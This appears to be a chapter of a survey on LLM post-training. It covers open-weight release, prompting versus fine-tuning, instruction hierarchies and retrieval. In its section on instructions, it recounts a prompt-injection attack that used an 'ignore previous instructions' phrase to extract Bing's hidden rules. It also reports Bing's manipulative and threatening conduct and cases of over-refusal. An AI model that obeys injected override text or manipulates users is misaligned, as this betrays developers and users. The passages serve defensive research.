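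The safeguards are also easier to remove. Anyone with the weights can switch off a filter or start from the base model, and further fine-tuning can weaken the safety training in a chat model. Licences do little to stop people who ignore them. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had adapted a Llama model for military use. Meta's terms prohibited this, and the company called it unauthorised, but it had no way to stop the researchers.

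Zuckerberg had answered some of this in an open letter in July 2024. He argued that open models should cause less accidental harm because more people can examine them. He also expected that if everyone had similar models, governments and large companies would keep smaller attackers' deliberate misuse in check because they have far more computing power.

In August 2026 Zuckerberg returned to the subject in an essay of about 6,500 words. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reported that he also criticised American restrictions, saying they helped foreign laboratories. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* quoted his reply to people who consider open release too dangerous, in which he called the idea that safety requires "an extreme concentration of power" inherently problematic.

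That is a serious argument about who should control AI, but published weights still can't be recalled. Even if power is too concentrated, a particular set of weights could be too dangerous to publish. The argument from scrutiny has a similar limit. If an outsider finds a flaw, honest developers can install a corrected model, but an attacker will keep the old one.

The risk of releasing a model's weights depends largely on what the model adds to the tools attackers already have. Llama 2 was weaker than GPT-4, and its red-teamers found that it could contribute only marginally to making weapons, so being unable to recall it probably did little harm. This reasoning is less reassuring for a model that can carry out long programming tasks by itself. Meta seemed to accept this when it kept Muse Spark closed for safety reasons and then gave the open version extra training. Outsiders can now test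 whether that training survives determined attempts to remove it, but only because the weights are already public.

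## How much a prompt can do

OpenAI, Google and Meta all invested heavily in post-training, but some researchers doubted that it taught a model much. OpenAI had suggested that post-training mostly unlocks abilities the base model already has. If so, a good prompt might get the same result without changing any weights. The opposing view is that post-training also gives a model abilities that no prompt would bring out. OpenAI's comparison of InstructGPT with a prompted GPT-3 couldn't settle the question, because two people had spent only an hour each on the prompt.

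### Anthropic's fourteen conversations

Askell and colleagues had tested prompting more thoroughly. Two of them wrote the 14 conversations in their long prompt without much planning, before the team built any tests. The assistant in these conversations is always polite, helpful and accurate, but no conversation shows it resisting a harmful request.

They tried the prompt on models with between 13 million and 52 billion weights. For the main test, the researchers wrote about 200 questions on helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and other behaviour. Each came with a better and a worse answer, and they checked which one the model favoured. They scored an answer a to a question q by

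score = log [P(a | q) / P(a)]

which measures how much more likely the answer becomes once the question is in the input. This matters because a long answer is always improbable word for word. Suppose the question raises the probability of a long, careful answer from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻³⁰, and that of a curt one from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵. The curt answer is still far more probable, but the question made the long one ten billion times as likely and the curt one only a thousand times, so the long one wins.

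Larger models did better on this test even without the prompt. The prompt raised their scores and increased the gains from size. It also helped on the harmlessness questions, although its example conversations contained no refusals. The researchers thought larger models were better at picking up the implied character of the assistant. The test had obvious limits. The models scored highest on honesty even though they made things up in conversation, which the researchers found "a bit ironic".

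The prompt also reduced toxic text when the model finished a sentence, and when the sentence's opening was itself toxic, the reduction grew with model size. But the comparison wasn't quite fair, because the researchers gave the unprompted model only the opening, while they gave the prompted model a request to finish the same opening with something non-toxic. Some of the improvement may have come from that request.

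The researchers measured the alignment tax by giving the models programming problems with and without the prompt. The prompt made the small models worse, presumably because its length confused them, but improved those with 13 and 52 billion weights. On Lambada, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, the prompt slightly lowered accuracy at every size. The alignment tax from prompting was therefore very small for large models.

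Contractors also chatted with pairs of models and made about 6,000 comparisons. They preferred a model prompted with all 14 conversations to one prompted with a single conversation. The researchers left out a model with no prompt because it would probably not have kept to the dialogue format. These comparisons therefore show that a longer prompt helped, but not how much better a prompted model was than the base model.

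### Turning a prompt into weights

A 4,600-word prompt takes up room in the model's limited input, and the computer has to process it along with the user's request. Askell and colleagues wanted to keep the prompt's effect without the text. Fine-tuning the model on the 14 conversations would have had a different effect. If a prompt lists the numbers from 1 to 63, the model predicts 64 next. If the model is fine-tuned on that list instead, it learns to predict lists of numbers, but not to start them at 64.

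Their solution was context distillation, which Meta and OpenAI later used for safety training. It starts with two copies of the model. One copy stays fixed and has the prompt C in its input. The other, with weights θ, gets no prompt. Both process text X from a large general collection, and training adjusts the second copy until its predictions match those of the first. The quantity that training reduces is

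L(θ) = D_KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X))

where p₀ is the fixed copy and D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Take the request about the moon landing, and suppose that only two continuations are possible. The fixed copy, with its prompt, gives 0.8 to an explanation and 0.2 to another exercise. The second copy starts with 0.1 and 0.9, so the loss is 0.8 · log(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 · log(0.2/0.9) ≈ 1.36. Once training has moved it to 0.7 and 0.3, the loss is only about 0.03.

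On many of the tests, the distilled model did about as well as the prompted one. Contractors preferred the prompted one 53% of the time, which the researchers considered weak evidence that the distilled model was slightly worse. Distillation was clearly better than fine-tuning on the conversations, but most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers also gave both models a short prompt.

Context distillation blurs the line between prompting and fine-tuning because it changes the model's weights but aims only to reproduce behaviour that a prompt already produced. It also has the same limits as the prompt. Askell and colleagues suspected that a prompt can only get a model to imitate some blend of its training text. For example, a prompted assistant may imply that it can book a flight because a helpful person could, which fails their requirement that it be honest about its own abilities.

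### A thousand examples

In May 2023, *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a paper by researchers at Meta and several universities, proposed a testable version of the sceptical view, called the superficial alignment hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities before post-training, and alignment only teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If that is right, a small number of examples should be enough to align a model.

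"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned the largest LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts and answers, without reinforcement learning. The researchers took 750 of them from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction, and 50 from a collection of standard language tasks. They wrote the other 200 themselves. The prompts varied widely, but the answers were all in the style of a helpful assistant.

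Crowdworkers then compared the model, also called LIMA, with five others on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's answer equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 46% against Anthropic's Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. These figures include ties, and crowdworkers preferred GPT-4's answer to LIMA's in the other 57% of comparisons. Using GPT-4 as the judge gave similar results. The researchers had written most of the test prompts themselves, and they admitted that the writers of the training and test prompts had been in contact. LIMA was still a surprisingly good assistant for a model fine-tuned on a thousand examples.

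Training a smaller model on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange answers didn't improve the grades ChatGPT gave it. Better answers and more varied prompts raised the grades.

LIMA was weaker on safety and in conversation. Its training data included only 13 toxic or malicious requests. It responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. When a user described a plan to quiet a neighbour's dog at night by slipping something into its food, LIMA recommended an antihistamine and gave dosage guidelines.

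In 6 out of 10 live conversations, LIMA failed to follow an instruction within three exchanges. In one conversation, it said it would travel back in time to watch the Apollo 11 landing. When the user asked it to turn this into a fictional essay, it began by repeating its previous answer almost word for word. When the user asked for a description of the landing, it described Buzz Aldrin stepping onto the moon before Neil Armstrong.

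Adding just 30 example conversations to the training data cut the failures from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. Zhou and colleagues took this as more evidence that the model already had the ability to converse. Their reading is reasonable, but the test was very small, with only ten conversations.

### Three examples and no training

LIMA showed that a little fine-tuning can achieve a lot. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) examined what would happen without any fine-tuning.

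They first looked at which tokens post-training changes. They had a chat model such as Llama 2-Chat answer a question, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the corresponding base model the question and the answer so far, and checked how it ranked the chat model's next token. Over 1,000 examples, that token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens whose ranking had changed most mostly concerned style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot". In an answer about Chihuahuas, the breed's name and the dog's size were already the base model's first choices.

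This is good evidence that most of the facts come from the base model, but weaker evidence that post-training is superficial. The base model was always continuing the chat model's words, and might never have begun the answer on its own. A few tokens can also change the rest of an answer. At these rates, a 250-token answer contains about 20 tokens that the base model was unlikely to choose, and one of them may be the "cannot" that turns the answer into a refusal.

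Lin and colleagues then wrote URIAL, a prompt with three fixed questions and answers and a set of general rules adapted from Llama 2-Chat's system prompt. At 671 words, it is about a seventh as long as Anthropic's. One question asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money, and the answer comforts the user, explains the ethical problem and suggests better responses. All three answers have a friendly opening, a detailed list and a short summary, a pattern the researchers chose because people liked it in ChatGPT's answers. URIAL needed no training, but its design drew on behavior that other models had learned through training.

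GPT-4 scored answers to 800 ordinary instructions for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored answers to 200 hostile ones for safety, all from 1 to 5. With the URIAL prompt, the base version of Mistral-7B averaged 4.63, compared with 4.44 for its maker's fine-tuned version. The largest Llama 2 base model scored 4.74 with the prompt, slightly above the 4.67 of the version Meta had trained with more than a million human comparisons. The smallest Llama 2 did better with Meta's training (4.47) than with the prompt (4.33), but the prompt raised the base model's safety score from 1.57 to 4.29.

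Lin and colleagues checked a sample against human comparisons and found 87.8% agreement. They also pointed out that fine-tuning can do harm. For instance, Llama 2-Chat refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery. But they thought programming, mathematics and agents might still need fine-tuning.

### The second question

The results looked less impressive on a test that other researchers had designed. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, used MT-Bench, in which a model answers a question and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 marks each answer out of 10. They compared nine base models using URIAL with the versions that the same developers had fine-tuned. Four of the nine pairs show the pattern:

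| Model | First answer: prompt | First answer: fine-tuned | Follow-up: prompt | Follow-up: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (v0.1) | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

On the first answer, the prompt beat fine-tuning only for Mistral-7B and Llama 2 70B, which were both in the original study. On the follow-up, the fine-tuned model won in all nine cases. The gap was widest for some of the most capable models, which is the opposite of what one would expect if better base models needed less post-training. (The developers had also improved their post-training by then, so the comparison doesn't isolate the quality of the base model.)

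URIAL contains only single questions and answers, which might explain the poor follow-ups. When Zhao and colleagues added a second turn to each example, the follow-up score of a small Llama 3.1 model rose from 5.31 to 6.44, compared with 7.73 for its fine-tuned counterpart. Using more examples also helped at first, but the benefit levelled off after 10 to 30. When both methods used the same examples, prompting and fine-tuning did about equally well on first answers, but fine-tuning was clearly better on follow-ups.

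Part of URIAL's success came from the text-generation settings rather than the prompt. Lin and colleagues made every model choose its most probable token and discouraged repetition. With those settings, the base model Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers without any examples or rules, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. Nearly all the prompt's effect came from its examples, and the written rules made no noticeable difference. This matters for commercial products, whose system prompts often consist mainly of rules.

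### Sounding right and being right

The studies so far relied heavily on judges who rated how good an answer seemed. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, showed that such a judge can reward the manner of a chatbot even when the answers are wrong. They fine-tuned one copy of a small Llama 3 base model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions to school mathematics problems. On new problems, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the mathematics copy 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers, it preferred the LIMA copy 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy 0.24% of the time.

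Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted the models' mistakes by type. Formatting errors largely disappeared after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling with more data. Accuracy P grew with the number of examples D roughly as a power law, P ∝ D^(1/b). If b were 5, ten times as much data would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. They concluded that the hypothesis was at best an over-simplification.

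Their results undermine the claim that a few examples are enough for every task. They don't show whether the extra examples taught the model to reason or only helped it use an existing skill more reliably. The answer depends on what counts as already having a skill.

### Measuring how much a model still needs

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced the vague word "superficial" with a length. For a task T and a target score δ, they define

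C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use a model with weights θ

C(T_δ) is the same measure of program length, but without access to the model. Under the hypothesis, C(T_δ) is very large and C(T_δ | θ) is small for many tasks. The program can contain a prompt, some training examples or a set of changes to the weights, all in compressed form, so the three methods can be compared by program length.

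For the same kind of school mathematics problems, a program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest of three base models to 72.2%. Without help, none of the three had scored above 29.6%. This strongly supports the hypothesis, because 545 bytes is too little to teach a model arithmetic. In general, the best very short programs used prompts, and the best medium-length ones used training examples. Changing the weights gave the highest scores but required the longest programs.

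Some evidence also supported the critics. The base model SmolLM3 needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best mathematics score of 58.4%. After its developers' post-training, the best score was 82.8%, and programs longer than about a kilobyte added very little. Post-training had made good performance much easier to reach and had also raised the maximum score. However, its data included training questions for this test, which may explain part of the gain.

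Vergara-Browne and colleagues also responded to a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, who had counted knowledge as superficial only if a model could express it after changes to its final layer. By that standard, mathematical reasoning wasn't superficial. Vergara-Browne and colleagues saw no reason to privilege the final layer, and found other programs that were both shorter and more accurate. No procedure can calculate the shortest program, though, so every length they report is only an upper limit.

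### Instructions that didn't hold

Businesses were concerned about whether a model would keep to its instructions with real users. They used system prompts to give an assistant its role, list the tools it could use and set limits, such as never giving legal advice. Some also put private information in these prompts, including passwords.

Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed how fragile instructions in a prompt could be. Microsoft released it to a limited number of people on 7 February 2023. Within days Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford, told it to ignore its previous instructions and asked what was written at the start of the document. It replied with its rules, which included keeping its internal name, Sydney, secret and avoiding controversial answers. Microsoft confirmed to The Verge that the rules were genuine.

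The chatbot also broke its rules without such a trick. In a two-hour conversation with the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, it told him it loved him and tried to persuade him that he was unhappily married. Other users reported insults and threats. Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and that it sometimes reflected the user's tone. On 17 February it limited conversations to five turns.

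The episode isn't a clean test of prompting, because the model's post-training may have been at fault. The chatbot ran on an early version of GPT-4, and Microsoft didn't disclose how much post-training it had received. But the rules failed to control the model's behaviour in long conversations, and Microsoft's quickest remedy was to make the conversations shorter.

Later research suggested one reason why instructions fade. To choose each new token, a model gives every earlier token a weight, called attention. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) adds up the weights on the system prompt to find its share of the attention. That share held fairly level while the model wrote a single reply but fell over successive turns, as the model drifted from its instructions. If the model had spread its attention evenly, the share would instead have shrunk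 steadily as the text grew. These results don't prove that the fall in attention caused the drift. Meta had already tried to correct such drift in Llama 2-Chat by training it with Ghost Attention.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

Liu's trick is an example of prompt injection, in which someone adds text that overrides the developer's instructions. The text can also come from a third party. For example, an email assistant might open a message containing instructions to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the email as one stream of tokens, so it may follow the instructions in the email.

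*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained a model to rank instructions by their source. The system prompt ranks highest, followed by the user's messages, then text that tools return, such as web pages. The model should follow a lower-ranking instruction if it fits with the higher ones. A bot that sells cars should switch to Spanish if a customer asks, but it shouldn't obey a customer who tells it to ignore its rules and sell a car for a dollar.

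OpenAI's researchers generated the training data automatically. To create examples of compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed the parts at different levels of priority. They then trained the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. When instructions conflicted, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-priority one, or to refuse if it could not proceed.

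Tasks such as translation needed a stricter approach, because any instruction in the text is more text to translate. For these tasks, Wallace and colleagues used context distillation. They gave a model an extra system prompt telling it not to follow instructions in the text, discarded the answers where it followed them anyway, and trained on the remaining answers with the extra prompt removed.

OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on this data and compared it with a similar model trained without it. Resistance to attacks that try to extract the system prompt improved by 63%. Resistance to jailbreaks improved by over 30%, although the data contained no jailbreak examples. General abilities stayed about the same, but the model became more likely to refuse harmless requests that looked like attacks.

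In an appendix, the researchers compare this training with a system prompt that set out the whole hierarchy, with numbered priorities. They gave the prompt to a model that had not been trained on the new data. The trained model resisted attacks far better than the prompted one, though in some tests using both worked best.

A developer could therefore describe the right behaviour exactly and still not get it reliably until someone changed the model's weights. When OpenAI first let developers use ChatGPT's model in March 2023, it warned in its documentation that the model didn't always follow system messages closely, and said it would train future models to follow them more closely. System prompts became more dependable largely because companies fine-tuned their models to obey them.

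The training hasn't solved the problem. Wallace and colleagues expected their model to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks. Two years later, *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) still described prompt injection as a weakness of nearly every kind of deployment. It proposed five levels of instruction, and training that treats violations of the platform's safety rules as more serious than violations of lower-level instructions.

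### What would settle the dispute

Fine-tuning can teach a model new facts. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events too recent for Llama 3's base model to know about, and found that post-training for reasoning made a model better at learning and using such information. A prompt could supply those facts, but it couldn't draw them out of a model that had never learned them. Researchers disagree about whether fine-tuning can also teach new skills, including following instructions.

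A fair test would start with a base model whose training data is public, so that researchers could make sure neither stage of training included the test questions. They would give one copy full post-training and the other the best prompt of, say, two kilobytes that a long automated search could find. They would then test both copies on problems with answers that a computer can check, in conversations of 20 turns or more, and against people trying to make them break their rules, without scoring how good the answers sounded.

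If the prompted copy kept up on all three, post-training would be little more than a way of selecting behaviour the base model already had. If it fell behind, a defender of the hypothesis could always say that a better prompt existed, and nobody could prove otherwise. That objection would become unconvincing if the gap stayed the same as researchers kept looking for better prompts and allowed longer ones. On the evidence so far, a prompted copy would probably do well on many of the single problems but fall behind in the long conversations and under attack.

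## Whether retrieval makes answers truthful and safe

Preference training teaches a model to give answers that people like, even though those answers may be false. Retrieval gives the model documents to work from and users sources to check, so it could make answers more truthful than training on human rankings alone. Google's researchers built search into LaMDA for this reason, and OpenAI had tried retrieval before ChatGPT. But a model can misread a good document or rely on a bad one. Retrieved documents may also make a model more likely to answer a harmful request, so truthfulness and harmlessness need separate tests.

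### How a passage becomes an answer

The system that Lewis and colleagues built starts work before anyone asks a question. A neural network called an encoder turns each of the 21 million Wikipedia passages into a list of numbers, known as an embedding, and the system stores these lists in an index. When a question arrives, another encoder turns it into a list of the same length. The system compares two lists by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results. With d(z) for the passage's embedding and q(x) for the question's, the retriever's weight for a passage is

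p_η(z | x) ∝ exp(d(z) · q(x))

The encoders have learned to give a passage a high score when it answers the question, even if it shares few words with the question. When Lewis and colleagues instead used a retriever that only looks for shared words, accuracy on a set of questions from Google users fell from 44.0% to 31.8%.

The system pairs the question with each of the passages that have the highest weights. For each pair, the generator estimates how probable a given answer is. The system then multiplies each estimate by its passage's weight and adds up the results.

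Suppose someone asks who stayed in lunar orbit during Apollo 11, and the retriever returns two passages, one about the crew with a weight of 0.8 and one about lunar orbits in general with a weight of 0.2. The generator gives "Michael Collins" a probability of 0.9 with the crew passage and 0.1 with the other, so the answer's total probability is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If the retriever had reversed the weights, the total would be only 0.26, even though it had still returned the crew passage.

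The training data contains only questions and answers, with no labels showing which passage is right. Training makes the correct answer more probable. In the example, the crew passage contributes 0.72 of the correct answer's 0.74 probability, or 97%, but the retriever gave it a weight of only 80%, so training raises that weight. Lewis and colleagues trained the question encoder and the generator this way but left the passage encoder unchanged, because changing it would have meant rebuilding the index.

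In another version of the system, the weighted sum happens separately for each token, so one answer can draw on several passages. When asked to write a quiz clue about Hemingway, the system relied on one passage for the title "The Sun Also Rises" and on another for "A Farewell to Arms". As a simplified example, assume that each title is a single token, both passages have a weight of 0.5, and a title has a probability of 0.9 given its own passage and 0.1 given the other. If one passage has to account for the whole answer, the probability of both titles is 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.09. If the system can switch passages, each title has a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the probability of both is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

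Lewis and colleagues tested whether the system's knowledge came from the index by asking it about 82 political offices that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. The system named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 index and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index. With the wrong year's index, accuracy fell to 12% or less. This is strong evidence that new documents can update a model without retraining, but the system still got about three in ten answers wrong with the right index.

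The system could also answer from the model's weights. When none of the retrieved passages contained the answer to one of the Google users' questions, the system still answered correctly 11.8% of the time. That is useful, but it means a reader can't assume that a statement came from the retrieved documents.

### Training a model to browse

Lewis and colleagues trained their system on known answers, most of them a few words long. Longer answers usually have no single right wording, so OpenAI used human preferences. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser that searched with Microsoft's Bing. At each step the model read a summary of its progress and the page it was on, then issued a command, such as searching, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. The browser saved each quoted passage as a reference. After at most 100 actions, the model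 wrote its answer with the question and references in view.

A base model hasn't been trained to use these commands, so people first used the browser to answer about 6,000 questions, nearly all from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate what they did. People then compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, and OpenAI trained a reward model on most of these comparisons. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one that the reward model scored highest. Reinforcement learning helped when the model wrote only one answer, but it added little when WebGPT picked the best of 64.

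In 56% of comparisons, counting ties as half, raters preferred this version's answers to those of the people who had demonstrated the browser. They preferred its answers to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. The comparison with the demonstrators is more informative, because both sides had references and followed similar instructions. Reddit users, by contrast, often want an original explanation, and many questions there get only a few careless answers.

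WebGPT's answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, were true 75% of the time and both true and informative 54% of the time. It beat GPT-3 on both measures but did worse than people. An answer of "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative. GPT-3 gave that reply to 49% of the questions when its prompt encouraged caution, while WebGPT nearly always tried to answer. WebGPT sensibly said that you might cut yourself if you smash a mirror. But when asked whether you will succeed if you dream of something and make a wish, it relied on a poor source and said that the power of thought can make wishes come true.

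The references were partly meant to help raters, because deciding whether a claim is true can take expert knowledge, while most people can judge whether a quoted passage supports it. But Nakano and colleagues recognised that rewarding a model for convincing raters can teach it to pick convincing references, even if they give a one-sided view of the evidence. WebGPT already tended to accept the assumptions in a question, which they considered an early sign of this problem. They suggested training models to find evidence both for and against a claim.

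They also warned that citations make an answer look more authoritative, so people may trust it too much. Retrieval had reduced one kind of error, but human preferences still shaped which sources the model looked for and how it used them.

### ChatGPT gets a browser

ChatGPT launched without retrieval. On 23 March 2023, OpenAI announced plugins that let the model use outside services, for example to find a flight or order groceries. OpenAI's own plugins included a web browser that drew on the WebGPT research, and the company published code for a plugin that searched an organisation's private documents. OpenAI warned that its testers had found ways for plugins to carry out prompt injection or send spam.

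Paying users got browsing and plugins in May. In July OpenAI switched browsing off because it sometimes displayed the full text of a web page when a user asked for it, which could bypass a publisher's paywall. Browsing returned in September, and OpenAI launched a fuller search feature in October 2024. By then, Google, Microsoft and several smaller companies also had products that searched the web and wrote cited answers.

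### Citations that don't support the claim

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) tested four of these products in February and March 2023. They gave each 1,450 questions, including real Google searches, new posts from Explain Like I'm Five and essay questions from an Oxford college's entrance exam. They left out ChatGPT and Bard, which didn't give citations beside their claims at the time.

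They measured citations in two ways:

citation recall = (statements that their citations fully support) ÷ (all statements about the external world)

citation precision = (citations that support their statement) ÷ (all citations)

Recall falls when a product makes claims without adequate sources, and precision falls when it cites sources that don't support what it says. Adding sources indiscriminately can therefore raise recall while lowering precision. People also rated how useful each answer seemed, from 1 to 5.

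| Product | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of statements, and 74.5% of citations supported the statement they were attached to. YouChat lowered the first average, but the other three systems still left about a third of their statements without full support.

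One answer in the study claimed that the James Webb Space Telescope had captured the first direct image of a planet outside our solar system, almost exactly the mistake Bard made in Google's advertisement. This time the answer cited a genuine NASA page, but the page was about the first such planet the telescope had confirmed. The NASA link would have given readers more reason to trust the claim, and they would have had to open the page to find that it was about something else.

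The products with the most accurate citations also seemed the least useful (a correlation of −0.96), although with only four products this could easily be a coincidence. Liu and colleagues reasonably suggested that copying from a page makes a citation accurate but may not answer the question. For example, when they asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution. If raters prefer smoother answers with worse citations, training on their preferences could make citations less accurate unless they also check the sources. OpenAI had asked WebGPT's raters to consider the sources, but people who press a thumbs-up button in a product seldom have time to do so.

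The audit is now old, and two of the four products have closed or changed drastically. It also measured whether claims had support, not whether they were true.

### When the source is wrong

Google had trouble with false sources in May 2024, when it began showing AI Overviews, summaries that a Gemini model writes above the ordinary search results, to everyone in the United States. Within days, users posted examples that recommended adding glue to pizza sauce to keep the cheese on and eating at least one small rock a day. The glue advice came from an old joke on Reddit, and the rock advice came from an article in the satirical newspaper The Onion that a geology software company had reposted.

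Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, responded on 30 May that AI Overviews generally didn't make things up in the way other language model products might, because they drew on top search results. She said that when they were wrong, it was usually because the system had misinterpreted the question or a nuance in the language of a web page, or because there was little good information available. For example, few people had written seriously about how many rocks to eat. Google limited its use of satire and forum advice, and tried to stop overviews from appearing for nonsensical questions.

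Reid's explanation fits these two cases well. It also shows why citations can't guarantee truth, since the answer about rocks would have scored perfectly on both of Liu and colleagues' measures. But the model also contributed to the error. Most people who read the Onion article would know it was a joke, but the model turned it into a recommendation and removed the clues that it was satire. Two years earlier, BlenderBot 3 had also passed on wrong details from its search results.

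The sources available for retrieval may get worse. *Search Engines Post-ChatGPT* (2024), a commentary on these products, argues that search engines will index more and more text written by language models, then use it to answer questions. An answer could then cite a source for an invented claim, and it would be harder to trace where the claim began. The risk is plausible, but the commentary doesn't measure how often this happens.

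By 2025, most leading chatbots could search the web. In October of that year, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers to questions about the news. The answers came from ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Of all the answers, 31% had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, and 20% had major accuracy problems, including invented or outdated details. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing.

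One of ChatGPT's errors was to name Francis as the current pope after he had died. Lewis and colleagues had used questions about who holds an office to show that a new index could update a model's answers, so either ChatGPT didn't search or it didn't use what it found.

The broadcasters have a stake in the results, since chatbots compete with them for readers and use their reporting. News is also a hard test because facts change quickly. The assistants were consumer versions from mid-2025, and newer ones may do better. Even so, professionals judged popular products in 14 languages, and their findings make it hard to argue that web access had solved the problem by then.

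### Why a model guesses

When a search finds nothing useful, models often answer anyway instead of saying so. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, September 2025), written by a team that included three OpenAI researchers, offers an explanation. Part of the explanation is that a base model can't work out facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, from other facts. When the researchers asked one model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

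They proved a lower limit on such errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no mistakes. The result assumes that the model's probabilities match the training text reasonably well. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be useless as a model of language.

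Retrieval should help a great deal with such facts, since a birthday that appears on a single page is hard to learn but easy to look up. But the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing, whether or not the model can search. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular tests they examined score answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know".

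They proposed that the instructions for each question state how confident the model needs to be. If the threshold is t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right can then expect

p − (1 − p) · t / (1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points. A model that is 95% sure should answer, because it can expect 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points. A model that is 60% sure would expect to lose 3 points, so it should say that it doesn't know.

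Kalai and colleagues wanted this scoring in the main tests that companies already use to compare models. A separate test for hallucination wouldn't change much if the others still rewarded guessing. Their proposal would also revive part of the original definition of honesty, in which Askell and colleagues wanted an assistant's confidence to match its accuracy. This scoring rewards a model for detecting when it is likely to be wrong.

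The arithmetic is sound, but it describes how to get the best score on a test. It doesn't show how much of the guessing in real products comes from developers trying to raise those scores, and Kalai and colleagues didn't train a model under the new rules to find out. Preference training is another possible cause, since raters may prefer a confident answer to an admission of ignorance. Both explanations suggest that search alone won't stop a model from guessing when its search fails. Search also won't stop mistakes that aren't caused by missing facts, such as miscounting the letters in a word.

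### More accurate and less safe

An accurate answer can still do harm. For example, a good source can make instructions for building a weapon more dangerous. Glaese and colleagues had already found that search sometimes helped Sparrow break its rules by supplying convincing pages that supported medical claims or stereotypes.

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested this on a larger scale, with 5,592 harmful questions and eleven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several versions of Llama. Each model answered each question once from its own knowledge and once with five Wikipedia paragraphs in its input. A version of Meta's Llama Guard then classified the answers as safe or unsafe.

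Eight of the eleven models gave clearly more unsafe answers when they were given retrieved documents. For a small Llama 3 model, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most robust, and its share stayed very low throughout.

About 82% of the small Llama 3 model's unsafe answers came when the documents from Wikipedia were harmless, so dangerous information in Wikipedia can explain only a minority of them. Only 5.3% of the sets of documents contained a harmful answer. The model gave unsafe answers 31.5% of the time with those sets and 7.9% of the time with the harmless ones, but the harmless ones were far more common.

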